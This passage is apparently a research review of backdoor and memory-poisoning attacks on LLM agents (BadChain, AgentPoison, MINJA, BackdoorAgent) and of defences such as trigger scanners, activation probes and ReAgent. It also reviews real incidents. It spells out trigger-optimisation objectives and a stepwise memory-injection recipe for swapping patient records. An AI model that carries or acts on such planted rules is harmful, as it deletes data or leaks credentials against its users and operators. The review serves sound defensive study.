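The ASR mainly reflects whether the model takes the planted step. Producing the exact answer the attacker wants is harder, because the model must first solve the problem correctly. On the hardest maths set, GPT-4 had an ASR of 82.4% with one trigger but gave the attacker's exact answer in 47.1% of cases.

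Accuracy on questions without the trigger is also a rough check for false triggers, since the payload turns a right answer into a wrong one. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school maths went from 91.2% with a clean prompt to 90.9% with a poisoned one. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the harder set fell from 59.6% to 42.6%. GPT-3.5 may have applied the planted step to questions without the trigger, or it may have reasoned worse, and it isn't possible to tell which from accuracy alone.

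The trigger's position in the question mattered on some tasks. The poisoned examples had it at the end. When the researchers moved it in the grade-school maths questions, GPT-4's ASR fell from 97% to 6% with the trigger in the middle and 10% with it at the beginning. On the common-sense and letter tasks, the attack worked almost equally well in every position. A user who happens to write the phrase elsewhere in a question might therefore not activate the rule, and a tester who puts it there might miss the backdoor.

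In this threat model, the attacker supplies both the examples and the trigger.

### Planning examples in the standing instructions

In *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to agents that use tools. Their plan-of-thought backdoor puts poisoned examples in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives an agent. Each example pairs a task containing the trigger with a plan that ends in a call to the attacker's tool. When a request contains the trigger, the model writes a similar plan, and the harness calls the tool.

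The attacker needs control of the system prompt, a malicious tool in the agent's toolkit and a trigger in the user's request. Like Xiang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues argue that a dishonest prompt-writing service or compromised input software could insert the trigger. Their default trigger is a pompous phrase that few people would write on their own.

They tested 13 models. The table shows results for some of them, along with the results of a direct prompt injection, in which the attacker adds an open instruction to the request telling the model to use the malicious tool.

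| Model | Normal tasks completed, no attack | Normal tasks completed, backdoored | ASR, backdoor | ASR, open instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.0% | 77.8% | 100% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.0% | 64.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.3% | 32.0% | 59.8% | 85.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 90.8% | 17.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.0% | 17.3% | 8.3% | 98.4% |
| Average of all 13 | 29.5% | 32.2% | 42.1% | 72.7% |

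GPT-4o's 100% is the highest of the 13 backdoor results and more than twice the average. All the rates are multiples of 0.25%, which suggests 400 cases per model. But the researchers used only five agents with two test tasks each, so most cases probably repeat the same ten tasks with a different malicious tool.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that more advanced models may be more susceptible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception, since it completed every normal task but followed the planted rule in only 17.5% of cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always called the malicious tool when the request openly told it to, so its backdoor rate was probably low because it didn't learn the rule from the examples.

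An attacker who can add a trigger to a request could add an open instruction instead. The last column shows that the instruction worked better on 11 of the 13 models. The backdoor was clearly more effective only on GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because the backdoor test covered only five of the benchmark's ten agents. It also doesn't measure the backdoor's main advantage, which is that the request looks harmless.

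The effect on normal work is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues define the third column's measure once as performance without the trigger and once as performance with it. Under either definition, the agent completes a task if it calls all the required tools, so an extra call to the malicious tool would not lower the score. None of the benchmark's seven measures is a false-trigger rate. The tools were simulated and returned fixed text, so the ASR measures how often the agent called the malicious tool, not whether any harm followed.

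### Records that the trigger retrieves

In both of these attacks, every prompt contains the poisoned examples, and the model has to detect the trigger. In *AgentPoison*, also from 2024, the poisoned examples are stored in the agent's memory, and the trigger causes the agent to retrieve them and add them to the prompt.

Such an agent stores past requests with their solutions. An encoder $E$ turns each stored request into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar vectors. When a new request arrives, the agent encodes it too, fetches the few records with the most similar vectors and puts them in the prompt as examples. The attack succeeds if the agent fetches poisoned records and then imitates them.

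The attacker computes a trigger $x$ that moves any request $q$ into an otherwise empty region of this space, where only the poisoned records lie. In simplified form, the search minimises

$$-\,\underbrace{\operatorname*{mean}_{q,\,n}\,\lVert E(q\oplus x)-c_n\rVert}_{\text{distance from ordinary requests}}\;+\;\lambda\,\underbrace{\operatorname*{mean}_{q}\,\lVert E(q\oplus x)-\bar E(x)\rVert}_{\text{spread of triggered requests}}$$

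Here $q\oplus x$ is the request with the trigger inserted, the points $c_n$ are the centres of clusters of ordinary requests, $\bar E(x)$ is the average vector of the triggered requests, and $\lambda$ balances the two aims. The search also favours triggers that read naturally and lead the model to the payload. It uses the encoder's internals, but triggers computed for one encoder often worked on others, including a closed one from OpenAI.

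The researchers attacked three agents by adding 20 poisoned records to a driving agent's 23,000 stored experiences, 4 to a question-answering agent's 10,000 Wikipedia passages and 2 to a health-records agent's roughly 700 past cases. The abstract gives a poisoning ratio below 0.1%, but the ratio for the health-records agent is nearly 0.3%. The table shows results for GPT-3.5 with one type of encoder, plus one result for Llama 3 with another.

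| Agent and model | Only poisoned records fetched | Planted action, once fetched | Harmful outcome | Accuracy without trigger, clean → poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, GPT-3.5 | 80.0% | 68.5% | 56.8% | 91.6% → 91.1% |
| Question answering, GPT-3.5 | 65.5% | 73.6% | 58.6% | 66.7% → 65.7% |
| Health records, GPT-3.5 | 98.9% | 97.9% | 58.3% | 73.0% → 72.9% |
| Health records, Llama 3 70B | 96.7% | 7.7% | 68.9% | 32.8% → 34.4% |

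The abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches the first column's average of 81.2% over all 12 combinations of agent, model and encoder type. Harmful outcomes average 62.6%.

Even the lower figure probably overstates the backdoor's effect. In the table's last row, the agent took the planted action in at most 11% of runs, yet 68.9% of runs ended in the harmful outcome, so most of that harm must have had another cause. In another test, which used a BadChain trigger on the question-answering agent with Llama 3, the agent fetched only poisoned records in 1.2% of runs and never took the planted action in those runs, but the harmful outcome still occurred in 45.1% of all runs. A weak agent makes many mistakes without being attacked. Running the same requests with a clean memory would show how many, but the published results for the clean agents report only accuracy.

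The retrieval step is more convincing. With a single poisoned record, the average retrieval rate was 62.0%. The trigger also tolerated changes, because the search compares vectors rather than exact words. When another model rephrased the trigger, the driving agent still fetched only poisoned records in 66.0% of runs. It remains unspecified who would put a computed trigger into the request.

### An attacker who can't edit other people's requests

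Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, object that a real attacker often can't write directly to an agent's memory or change what another user types. Their attack, MINJA, assumes the attacker has only an ordinary account.

In their medical example, the attacker wants the agent to give one patient another patient's prescription:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about the victim's patient ID and adds a false claim that the data is now under another ID.
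2. The agent accepts the claim, looks up the wrong patient and stores the request with its reasoning.
3. The attacker repeats the question with less and less of the claim. The agent fetches its own earlier records as examples and keeps making the same switch.
4. Eventually the memory contains a normal-looking question followed by reasoning that switches patients.
5. The victim later asks about their own ID. The agent fetches the similar records and imitates them.

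The victim supplies the trigger by asking a normal question in ordinary language, although a trigger such as a patient ID is specific enough to select one person. This answers the objection that the attacker would have to edit the user's request. However, the attacker has to choose the victim's term in advance, and the payload can only replace one thing with another.

The researchers tested nine pairs of terms for each combination of agent, data and model. The planting rate is the share of the attacker's requests that produced the intended reasoning. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of later requests containing the victim's term in which the agent repeated that reasoning.

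| Task | Model | Planting rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, swapped patients | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Health records, swapped drugs | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Web shopping, swapped products | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Web shopping, swapped products | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

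On requests without the victim's term, average performance fell by less than 2 percentage points, except on multiple-choice questions, where it fell by 10. The shopping result resembles the sneakers attack by Yang and colleagues, but this attack did not involve training the model.

MINJA needs a memory that users share. If each user has a separate one, the attacker must first take over the victim's account. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), a study of poisoning through tools, raises this as a general objection, calling such attackers impractical because they would need the user's credentials. That criticism is fair where memories are separate, but in a shared memory the attacker's own account is enough. It is less clear how common shared memories are. Dong, Xu and colleagues cite several agent frameworks and a ChatGPT setting called "Improve the model for everyone", but the setting's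 name sounds more like consent to training than a shared memory.

The memories in these tests were also small. The health-records agent started with 4 harmless records, and other users added 50 requests. The attacker had 15 requests for each pair and, in the patient experiment, shortened the false claim four times. If the attacker sent every version, that makes 75 submissions, so poisoned records may have outnumbered harmless ones. When the researchers raised the number of harmless requests from 25 to 100, the ASR fell from 68.9% to 31.1% for swapped patients, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% for swapped drugs, and it hardly changed for shopping.

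*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes MINJA's test settings as largely idealised or controlled. *SMSR* (2026), a paper on defences, reports that Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues also found that legitimate records dilute such attacks. Even 100 harmless requests are few compared with the driving agent's 23,000 experiences.

Later attacks relax different assumptions. In *MemPoison* (2026), the attacker plants a record through conversation alone, but the record stays dormant until a later request contains a computed trigger, so someone must again supply the trigger. The researchers chose this design partly because they consider MINJA too dependent on particular questions. That criticism is only partly right, because MINJA's test questions were separate from the planted ones but contained the same term. *InjecMEM* (2026) reduces the planting to a single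 interaction. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), the agent reads a poisoned observation in one session, writes it to memory and may retrieve it in another. The attacker changes neither the system prompt nor any request.

### BackdoorAgent's persistence figures

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, put seven published attacks into one framework and ran them on newer models. They divide each step of an agent's work into a plan $p_t$, retrieved memory $m_t$ and a tool result $o_t$. The agent adds all three to its context $x_t$:

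$$x_{t+1} = x_t \cup \{p_t,\, m_t,\, o_t\}$$

Poisoned text that enters at any stage therefore remains available at later steps. The payload differs across the four applications. In question answering, the agent gives a wrong answer; in coding, it performs a destructive operation such as deleting a database; in web shopping, it buys the wrong item; and in driving, it stops suddenly.

Feng and colleagues call a trigger persistent if, once planted at one stage, it continues to affect later steps through these reused plans, memories and results. For GPT models, they report persistence of 43.58% when the trigger enters through the plan, 77.97% through memory and 60.28% through a tool. However, they define no separate measure of persistence, and their results table gives the same three numbers as average attack success rates. These rates count a payload at the first step the same as one many steps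 later, so they don't measure how long a trigger's influence lasts.

The averages can be reproduced from the individual results for GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, but only by leaving out web shopping, which the researchers tested on GPT-4o mini alone. Including it lowers all three:

| Stage | Attacks in the GPT average | Reported | With web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | BadChain | 43.58% | 37.4% |
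| Memory | PoisonedRAG, TrojanRAG, AgentPoison | 77.97% | 67.6% |
| Tools | AdvAgent, DemonAgent | 60.28% | 52.2% |

The planning figure comes from BadChain alone, because the framework's other planning attack, BadAgent, requires access to the model's weights. The tool figure combines two attacks with very different averages outside web shopping, 87.7% for AdvAgent and 32.9% for DemonAgent.

In Feng and colleagues' formal description of the seven attacks, the trigger enters through a plan, a memory or a tool result, and the request is the same in the clean and triggered runs. The original studies of BadChain, AgentPoison and BadAgent's active attack instead put the trigger in the request. The 43.58% is therefore not an estimate of how often a phrase typed by a user would activate a backdoor.

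The figures for normal work have a similar problem. Feng and colleagues say they measured accuracy on the same triggered runs as the ASR. For GPT-4o mini on question answering, the PoisonedRAG attack has an ASR of 91.3% and an accuracy of 56.3%. If a successful attack means a wrong answer, at least 47% of the answers would have to be both right and wrong. The accuracy may come from separate runs without the trigger, and would then measure normal work, but the paper's description doesn't support that.

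The results for individual closed models vary too much for an average to be useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out BadChain's payload in 1.0% of coding cases and 97.4% of web-shopping cases, while GPT-4o mini did so in 61.1% of coding cases and 0% of web-shopping cases.

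## Tests of defences, by who supplies the trigger

A defender can retrain a suspect model, search it for a trigger, filter the requests or check the agent's actions. What works depends partly on the trigger. A filter that removes meaningless code words may not stop a trigger that is an ordinary request, such as one for sneakers. The June survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) still describes dedicated defences for agents as comparatively scarce.

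### Further training on clean data

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested whether a developer could remove BadAgent's backdoors by training the altered model again on clean records. They used half of each task's records to plant the backdoor, 30% for the later clean training and the rest for testing. A defender usually doesn't know which layers of the model the attacker changed, so they ran the defence with and without that knowledge. The figures are averages over the three models:

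| Task | Defender knows the altered layers | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system, phrase in the request | Yes | 98.3% | 100% |
| Operating system, phrase in the request | No | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| Web shopping, planted product | Yes | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| Web shopping, planted product | No | 95.4% | 94.4% |

The fall to 96.7% comes entirely from AgentLM-13B, which went from 95% to 90%. With about 20 test cases, that is a single case.

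The defence was modest. If the collection held about 200 operating-system records, the clean set contained only about 60. Both stages also used QLoRA, which had produced a backdoor with a 100% attack success rate even with the least poisoned data. The weaker backdoors made with AdaLoRA might have been easier to remove.

Wang and colleagues don't explain the failure, but a likely reason is that clean data never exercises the planted rule. Training on a clean set $D$ minimises

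$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log p_\theta(a\mid s), \qquad \text{with } T(s)=0 \text{ for every } s \text{ in } D$$

This sum includes only the normal branch of the policy. Two models that behave identically on ordinary requests have the same loss, even if one downloads malware when a request contains the trigger phrase. Because the two branches share weights, clean training may damage the backdoor rule by accident, but the loss does not penalise it.

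Training records that pair the trigger with a normal action would weaken the backdoor. A developer who collects real requests will collect some about sneakers without knowing that the word is a trigger, but will almost never collect a secret phrase. Clean training should therefore be more likely to remove backdoors with ordinary-language triggers, provided the clean records come from the right kind of task.

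Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, report a test close to this case. Their agent managed databases, and the word "update" made it delete rows. They trained it further on ordinary chat conversations. After three passes over the data, the attack success rate was 95% with 1,000 conversations and 93% with 3,000. Chat conversations rarely include an agent updating a database correctly, so it is still unclear whether real database records would work better.

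Retraining a model can itself be risky. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning triggers the backdoor.

### Looking for unusual thoughts

Yang and colleagues adapted DAN, a detector built for text classifiers, to their shopping agents. While the agent writes a thought, the model computes internal vectors called hidden states. The detector measures how far such a vector $h$ lies from those of clean thoughts, using the Mahalanobis distance:

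$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average clean vector and $\Sigma$ describes how clean vectors vary. A deviation counts more in directions where clean thoughts vary little.

The researchers report two measures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned case gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The false acceptance rate depends on a threshold. Yang and colleagues set it so that the detector rejects 5% of clean cases, then counted the poisoned cases that still passed. The ranges cover two ways of summarising the hidden states of a thought:

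| Trigger | Defender knows the affected step | AUROC | Poisoned cases that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the request | No | 74.4% | 95–96% |
| In the request | Yes | 81.3–82.2% | 82.6–90.8% |
| In the search results | No | 61.6–65.4% | 100% |
| In the search results | Yes | 67.9–69.1% | 100% |

When the step is unknown, as it realistically would be, the detector catches 4 to 5% of the poisoned cases if the trigger is in the request and none if it is in the search results. Rejecting 5% of all cases at random would do at least as well. The AUROC of 74% looks better because it covers every threshold, including those that would reject a large share of innocent requests.

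Yang and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. First, an agent writes a thought in every round, whereas a classifier produces one output, so the defender can't tell in advance which thought will be affected. Second, the attack shows up only as a short phrase in a long thought. The second reason probably matters more, since identifying the affected thought for the detector raised the AUROC by only 7 or 8 points for triggers in the request and 4 to 6 points for triggers in the search results. The test also used a mild payload, a brand name. A thought about deleting a directory might be easier to detect.

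Feng and colleagues had similar trouble when they compared the probabilities that an agent's model gave to its output with those of a reference model. The differences didn't reliably separate clean runs from triggered ones.

Classifiers trained to detect backdoored behaviour have done much better on models without tools. Matsuoka describes linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes detected, with an AUROC above 99%, when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Some of them were trained on examples that didn't contain the trigger. Such a probe could in principle work no matter who supplies the trigger, because it detects the coming misbehaviour instead of particular words. Matsuoka warns that the result may not hold for another family of models, or for a backdoor whose maker trained it to evade a known probe.

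### Recovering an unknown trigger

If a defender can find the trigger before anyone uses it, it doesn't matter who would have typed it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the payload, and no retraining. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples, and works in four steps:

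1. It gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message, so that the model writes a message of its own. It repeats this with 510 sampling settings, and the outputs often include poisoned training examples with the trigger in them.
2. It searches the outputs for recurring pieces of text.
3. It scores short sequences from those pieces by how much they act like a trigger.
4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's answers change.

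The score in step 3 is an average over several ordinary prompts $p$, and a low value means that the candidate $x$ is suspicious:

$$L(x)=\operatorname*{mean}_{p}\big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attention}}(x,p)+\delta\,L_{\text{entropy}}(x,p)+\zeta\,L_{\text{divergence}}(x,p)\big]$$

The attention term is low if the model gives the candidate little weight while processing the rest of the prompt, as if it handled the trigger separately. The entropy term is low if one continuation becomes nearly certain. The divergence term is low if the answer the model would have given without the candidate becomes improbable. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each term.

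Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, a code word made the model repeat a fixed hostile sentence. In the other six, a line stating the year made it write insecure code. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 (88%) and five of the six. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models in the fixed-sentence test, but with so few models, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 25%.

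The 41 models have the same trigger and payload but differ in base model, training method and random seed. The 88% therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor, and is weaker evidence of how many kinds it can find. The researchers also put the trigger into half of the training examples, compared with 2.6% in the strongest shopping attack by Yang and colleagues. A model may memorise such a small set of examples less thoroughly.

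None of the payloads was a tool call. The search for candidate triggers doesn't depend on the payload, but the last step does. In that step, the scanner compares the wording of answers to detect a fixed sentence, and runs a security analyser to detect insecure code. A version for agents would have to offer the model tools and compare the calls it makes with and without each candidate. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that users could add other tests of this kind.

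The method particularly suits phrases in the request because the model starts by writing a user's message, which is where such a phrase would have been in the poisoned records. A trigger in a tool result would come later in the record and might not appear in the output at all. The trigger's position could still be a problem, because the scanner puts candidate triggers before the prompt, whereas BadAgent's phrase comes at the end.

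The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token code word set off the payload about half the time. In one larger model, the scanner recovered a string that barely resembled the code word but produced the payload in every test. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted ones could activate backdoors in chat models. These alternative triggers help defenders and make the backdoor harder to keep secret, since users are more likely to set it off by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can train the model to ignore alternative triggers, but they didn't test the scanner against such a model.

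### Triggers without a fixed string

A scanner that looks for recurring text will find little if the trigger is a topic or a tone. *You Are the Trigger* also cites triggers made of several short strings scattered over a conversation. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on their own model, which has a backdoor that reacts to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter but not to a mere mention of the books. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples, which made up about 5% of the training data.

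The researchers' own method trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden rule, because these prompts don't contain the trigger. The researchers then run both models on a wider set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ. Prompts close to the trigger should rank highest, so a person can read the top of the list to guess the trigger.

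The ranking score for the top ten places, where 1 is a perfect order, was 0.74 for the Harry Potter backdoor, compared with 0.01 for a random order. It was 0.32 for a backdoor that needs both a claim to work for the government and a question about policy.

These results depend on which prompts are in the wider set. Another language model, which was not told that any backdoor existed, wrote 518 groups of prompts for broad coverage. The researchers also specified a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain them. That is plausible for prompts about Harry Potter, but less so for prompts that combine topics in an unusual way. The suspect models were chat models, so the method's value for agents is still unknown.

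Agent operators often know which payloads they fear, such as deleting a directory, and could search for what leads to them. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover a trigger's meaning from a known payload. They looked for internal changes that make a model produce the payload, then interpreted those changes as concepts. The method worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Checking the run for inconsistencies

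ReAgent, the defence that Li, Liang and colleagues propose, makes two checks on what the agent does with a request. At each step, it checks whether the action fits the preceding thought. When the task is over, it has the model reconstruct the user's request from the thoughts alone and compares the result with the real request. If a user asked the agent to update a row and the thoughts also mention deleting other rows, the reconstructed request will contain a deletion that the user never asked for.

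One check is meant to catch a payload that appears only in the action, since it contradicts the thought, and the other is meant to catch a payload that appears in both the thought and the action, since it leaves a trace in the reconstructed request.

The researchers tested this on agents whose triggers were ordinary words in the user's request: ".txt" for an operating-system agent, "update" for a database agent and "sneaker" for a shopping agent. They poisoned half of the training data. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of attacks that escape detection. The ranges cover GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, except in the pruning test, which left out GPT-3.5 Turbo.

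| Task and payload | ASR, request rephrased | ASR, model pruned | ASR, ReAgent | False alarms, ReAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files, thought and action | 46–58% | 70–74% | 24–30% | 4–5% |
| Files, action only | 80–90% | 69–77% | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Database, thought and action | 97–99% | 95–96% | 4–10% | 6–8% |
| Database, action only | 97–99% | 96–97% | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Shopping, thought and action | 84–97% | 92–98% | 12–37% | 16–24% |
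| Shopping, action only | 89–98% | 88–99% | 10–48% | 12–22% |

ReAgent outperformed the alternatives in every test, often by a wide margin. With GPT-4o on the file tasks, it missed 12% of attacks and wrongly flagged 6% of normal runs. SelfCheckGPT, an older method that compares several sampled responses, missed 23% of attacks on the same tasks, a smaller gap than with weaker models.

At these rates, most alarms in everyday use would still be false. Suppose 0.2% of 100,000 requests contain the trigger. With the GPT-4o figures, ReAgent would catch at most 176 of the 200 attacks and flag about 5,990 harmless runs, so roughly one alarm in 35 would be real. ReAgent explains each alarm, which would make it easier to separate the real ones from the false ones.

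Li, Liang and colleagues trace the false alarms to two causes. The reconstructed request may be imprecise, for example "within my price range" where the user wrote "below $40.00", or the model may not recognise that two differently worded requests mean the same thing. They also acknowledge that ReAgent struggles to detect a payload that fits the request, such as buying Adidas sneakers when the user asked for sneakers.

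ReAgent also makes the comparison with the user's request only after the agent has finished, by which time the rows have been deleted. The attack success rate (ASR) counts such an attack as stopped, although the operator has only learned about it afterwards. A harness could run the check before each irreversible action, but the check would then have fewer of the agent's thoughts to work from.

In ReAgent, the suspect model checks its own runs for consistency. Li, Liang and colleagues see this as an advantage because the defence needs no second model, and they assume that a backdoored agent can still explain its reasoning accurately. An attacker who knows about ReAgent could train the model to label its malicious runs consistent. Using a trusted model for the checks would prevent this but would require running a second model.

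### Matching defences to suppliers

None of these tests varied who supplies the trigger. The table combines their results with inferences from the threat models:

| Supplier | Defence | What it leaves open | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker with an account | Authentication, and tool calls limited to the requester's own rights | Payloads within the attacker's rights | Inferred |
| Ordinary user | Tests on realistic requests, topic by topic | Untested topics, and payloads that look like normal choices | Partly tested |
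| Victim given someone else's words | Display of the full text and its origin before submission | Phrases that look harmless | Inferred |
| Software that edits the request | Comparison of the user's text with the final prompt | Text that changes routinely, such as the date | Inferred |
| Any of them | Limits on what the agent may do | Payloads within the limits | Partly tested |

Checking each tool call against the requester's permissions prevents users from accessing other customers' records with a secret phrase. Authentication alone gives less protection, since a paying customer can log in and type the phrase. However, it ties every attempt to an account and makes it harder to try one phrase on many agents anonymously.

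Some filters might catch the phrase before it reaches the agent. Wang and colleagues suggest looking for anomalous inputs, and Zhang and Pei note that inserted tokens can look unnatural in their context. Li, Liang and colleagues tested ONION, a filter that ranks the words of a request by how much they disturb its fluency. It ranked a meaningless two-letter trigger from earlier research as most suspicious, but ranked the everyday triggers below about 21 other words. So a filter can help against a random code, whether an attacker types it or a compromised template inserts it, but it probably wouldn't flag BadAgent's "you know", which is fluent English.

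Rephrasing the request may work better against trigger phrases that the request doesn't need. It failed in the ReAgent tests, but those covered only words that the request needed. No one can rephrase a request for sneakers without mentioning sneakers or something close to them. A trusted model that rewrote a request would probably leave out a casual remark at the end, because the remark carries no instruction.

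When the trigger is ordinary language, the operator can test the agent with requests like those users send. Grouping these requests by topic makes the payload easier to recognise. In the version of the sneakers attack with the trigger in the search results, the backdoored agent bought the attacker's brand in 78% of cases, and a clean agent did so in 9%. An operator could run ten sneaker requests and raise an alarm if five or more end with a purchase of that brand. If the runs are independent, this test would catch the backdoored agent about 99% of the time and wrongly flag the clean one about 0.1% of the time.

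Ten requests are therefore enough on the right topic, and most of the effort goes into covering enough topics. The tester must also know how often a clean agent would choose each brand, because a popular brand may account for half of the purchases without any attack. Running the same requests on a trusted model would show this. The tests should use the exact version of the model that users will get. AGENTQ (September 2026) indicates that a clean result at one numerical precision (the number of bits that store each weight) does not show that the same model is clean at another.

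A victim who pastes a prompt from a website, or opens a link that fills in the input box, would benefit from a display of the full text and its origin. The text alone may not help much, because an attacker would choose a phrase that looks harmless. Knowing the origin gives the victim a reason to retype the request in their own words, and lets the harness withhold risky tools from requests that contain outside text. The display would also have to mark words that first appeared in the agent's own answers, to cover the attack in which the model suggests a software library and the user's naming it triggers the backdoor.

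The same display would expose software that changes a request after the user has sent it, but some additions are routine. In *SilentCall* (2026), the trigger is the system date, and the agent sends out credentials only if the year is 2026. A date in a prompt would not look suspicious, so defenders have to look at the agent's actions instead.

*SilentCall* does this with defences that inspect tool calls and need neither the model's weights nor its training data. It reports that Zhang and Pei's topic-triggered data-theft attack defeated rerankers, which reorder search results by relevance, and two guardrail products, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard.

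Limits on tools, network access and spending apply no matter who supplies the trigger, because they take effect after the model has chosen an action. An agent that can contact only approved servers can't send a carer's details to the attacker's server, unless the attacker controls an approved one. Their protection depends on the payload. A spending cap would have blocked the $10,000 product in BadAgent's shopping task, but it would let through a pair of Adidas sneakers within the user's budget.

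## What has been observed in deployed systems

The success rates in the experiments all come from systems that researchers had backdoored themselves. Evidence that anyone has done the same to a system in everyday use would have to come from incident reports, security advisories and tests of released products. Matsuoka reviewed such sources up to 5 August 2026 and graded the evidence in them:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
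|---|---|---|
| A | Researchers built the attack and measured it in a controlled setting | BadAgent |
| B | A real product or released model shows a security problem, without proof of malice or of how common it is | EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot with no known victims |
| C | A confirmed malicious artifact or a real compromise | 157 malicious add-ons for agents, called skills, in public registries |
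| D | A claim about someone's ability or motive, without a technical observation | A suspicion based only on who made a model |

Each grade applies to a single step of an attack. Even if every step has occurred in a confirmed incident, the whole attack may never have happened. The whole attack gets a C only if a single real incident included every step and investigators established the cause.

### What Matsuoka looked for and didn't find

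Matsuoka found no public case of the complete attack he models, in which many agents carry the same dormant rule, a later message activates it, and the agents destroy files, repositories and backups on a scale their operators can't contain. This doesn't rule out smaller backdoors, such as a secret phrase that opens one company's customer database, because they would be far too small to count as cases of that attack.

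Matsuoka also found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of a released model. This second finding does cover small backdoors, but only those in weights. Neither finding covers a rule planted in the memory or standing instructions of a single deployed agent. He limits both findings to the sources he reviewed, which he chose to support his analysis and doesn't present as an exhaustive survey.

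Four of the confirmed incidents in his review come close to parts of the chain:

| Incident | What the attackers' code was meant to do | When it acted |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q coding extension, July 2025 | Direct an agent to delete local files and cloud resources, from inside an official release | Never, because of a syntax error |
| Nx software packages, August 2025 | Use coding agents already on the machine to find sensitive files | When the malware ran |
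| Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025 | Spread through 796 software packages, steal credentials and, as a fallback, wipe the user's home directory | The wipe depended on failure to spread and send out data |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | Add itself to the startup settings of coding agents, from about 323 packages | At the start of a session |

None of these attacks was triggered by words in a user's request. The wipe in Shai-Hulud 2.0 had a hidden condition, but ordinary program code checked it, not a language model. Matsuoka notes that malicious packages are often more reliable than learned backdoors. This may be one reason no one has found a learned backdoor in a deployed system, since an attacker who can get code onto a machine has little need to train a model to fetch it.

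No confirmed case of a request-triggered backdoor seems to have surfaced between August and mid-November 2026, although there were new demonstrations. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how to plant a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons, without retraining. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the edited neurons rarely activate in normal use, and a change of date could make the agent download and run an attacker's program. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, which is some evidence that they are not using it, because the company monitors so many computers. However, Microsoft may have missed uses it would not recognise, and its observation does not cover other techniques.

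Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, says in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the threat deserves preparation but that Microsoft's framing "gets ahead of the evidence". Two days after the first announcement, Microsoft published further research, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), on how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

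### Political terms and insecure code

The closest thing to a trigger phrase observed in a widely used model involves DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that the model wrote less secure code when its prompt mentioned certain politically sensitive subjects. CrowdStrike ran the open weights of the full 671-billion-parameter model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service couldn't affect the results.

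The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied one line of the system prompt. The line identified whom the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, and had no bearing on the tasks. They used 121 versions of the line and ran each combination of task and version five times, for a total of 30,250 responses per model. A second language model then rated the security of each response from 1 to 5.

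DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases with no addition to the prompt, and in 27.2% with an added line that mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the 19% baseline. The absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points, or about one more vulnerable program in every 12.

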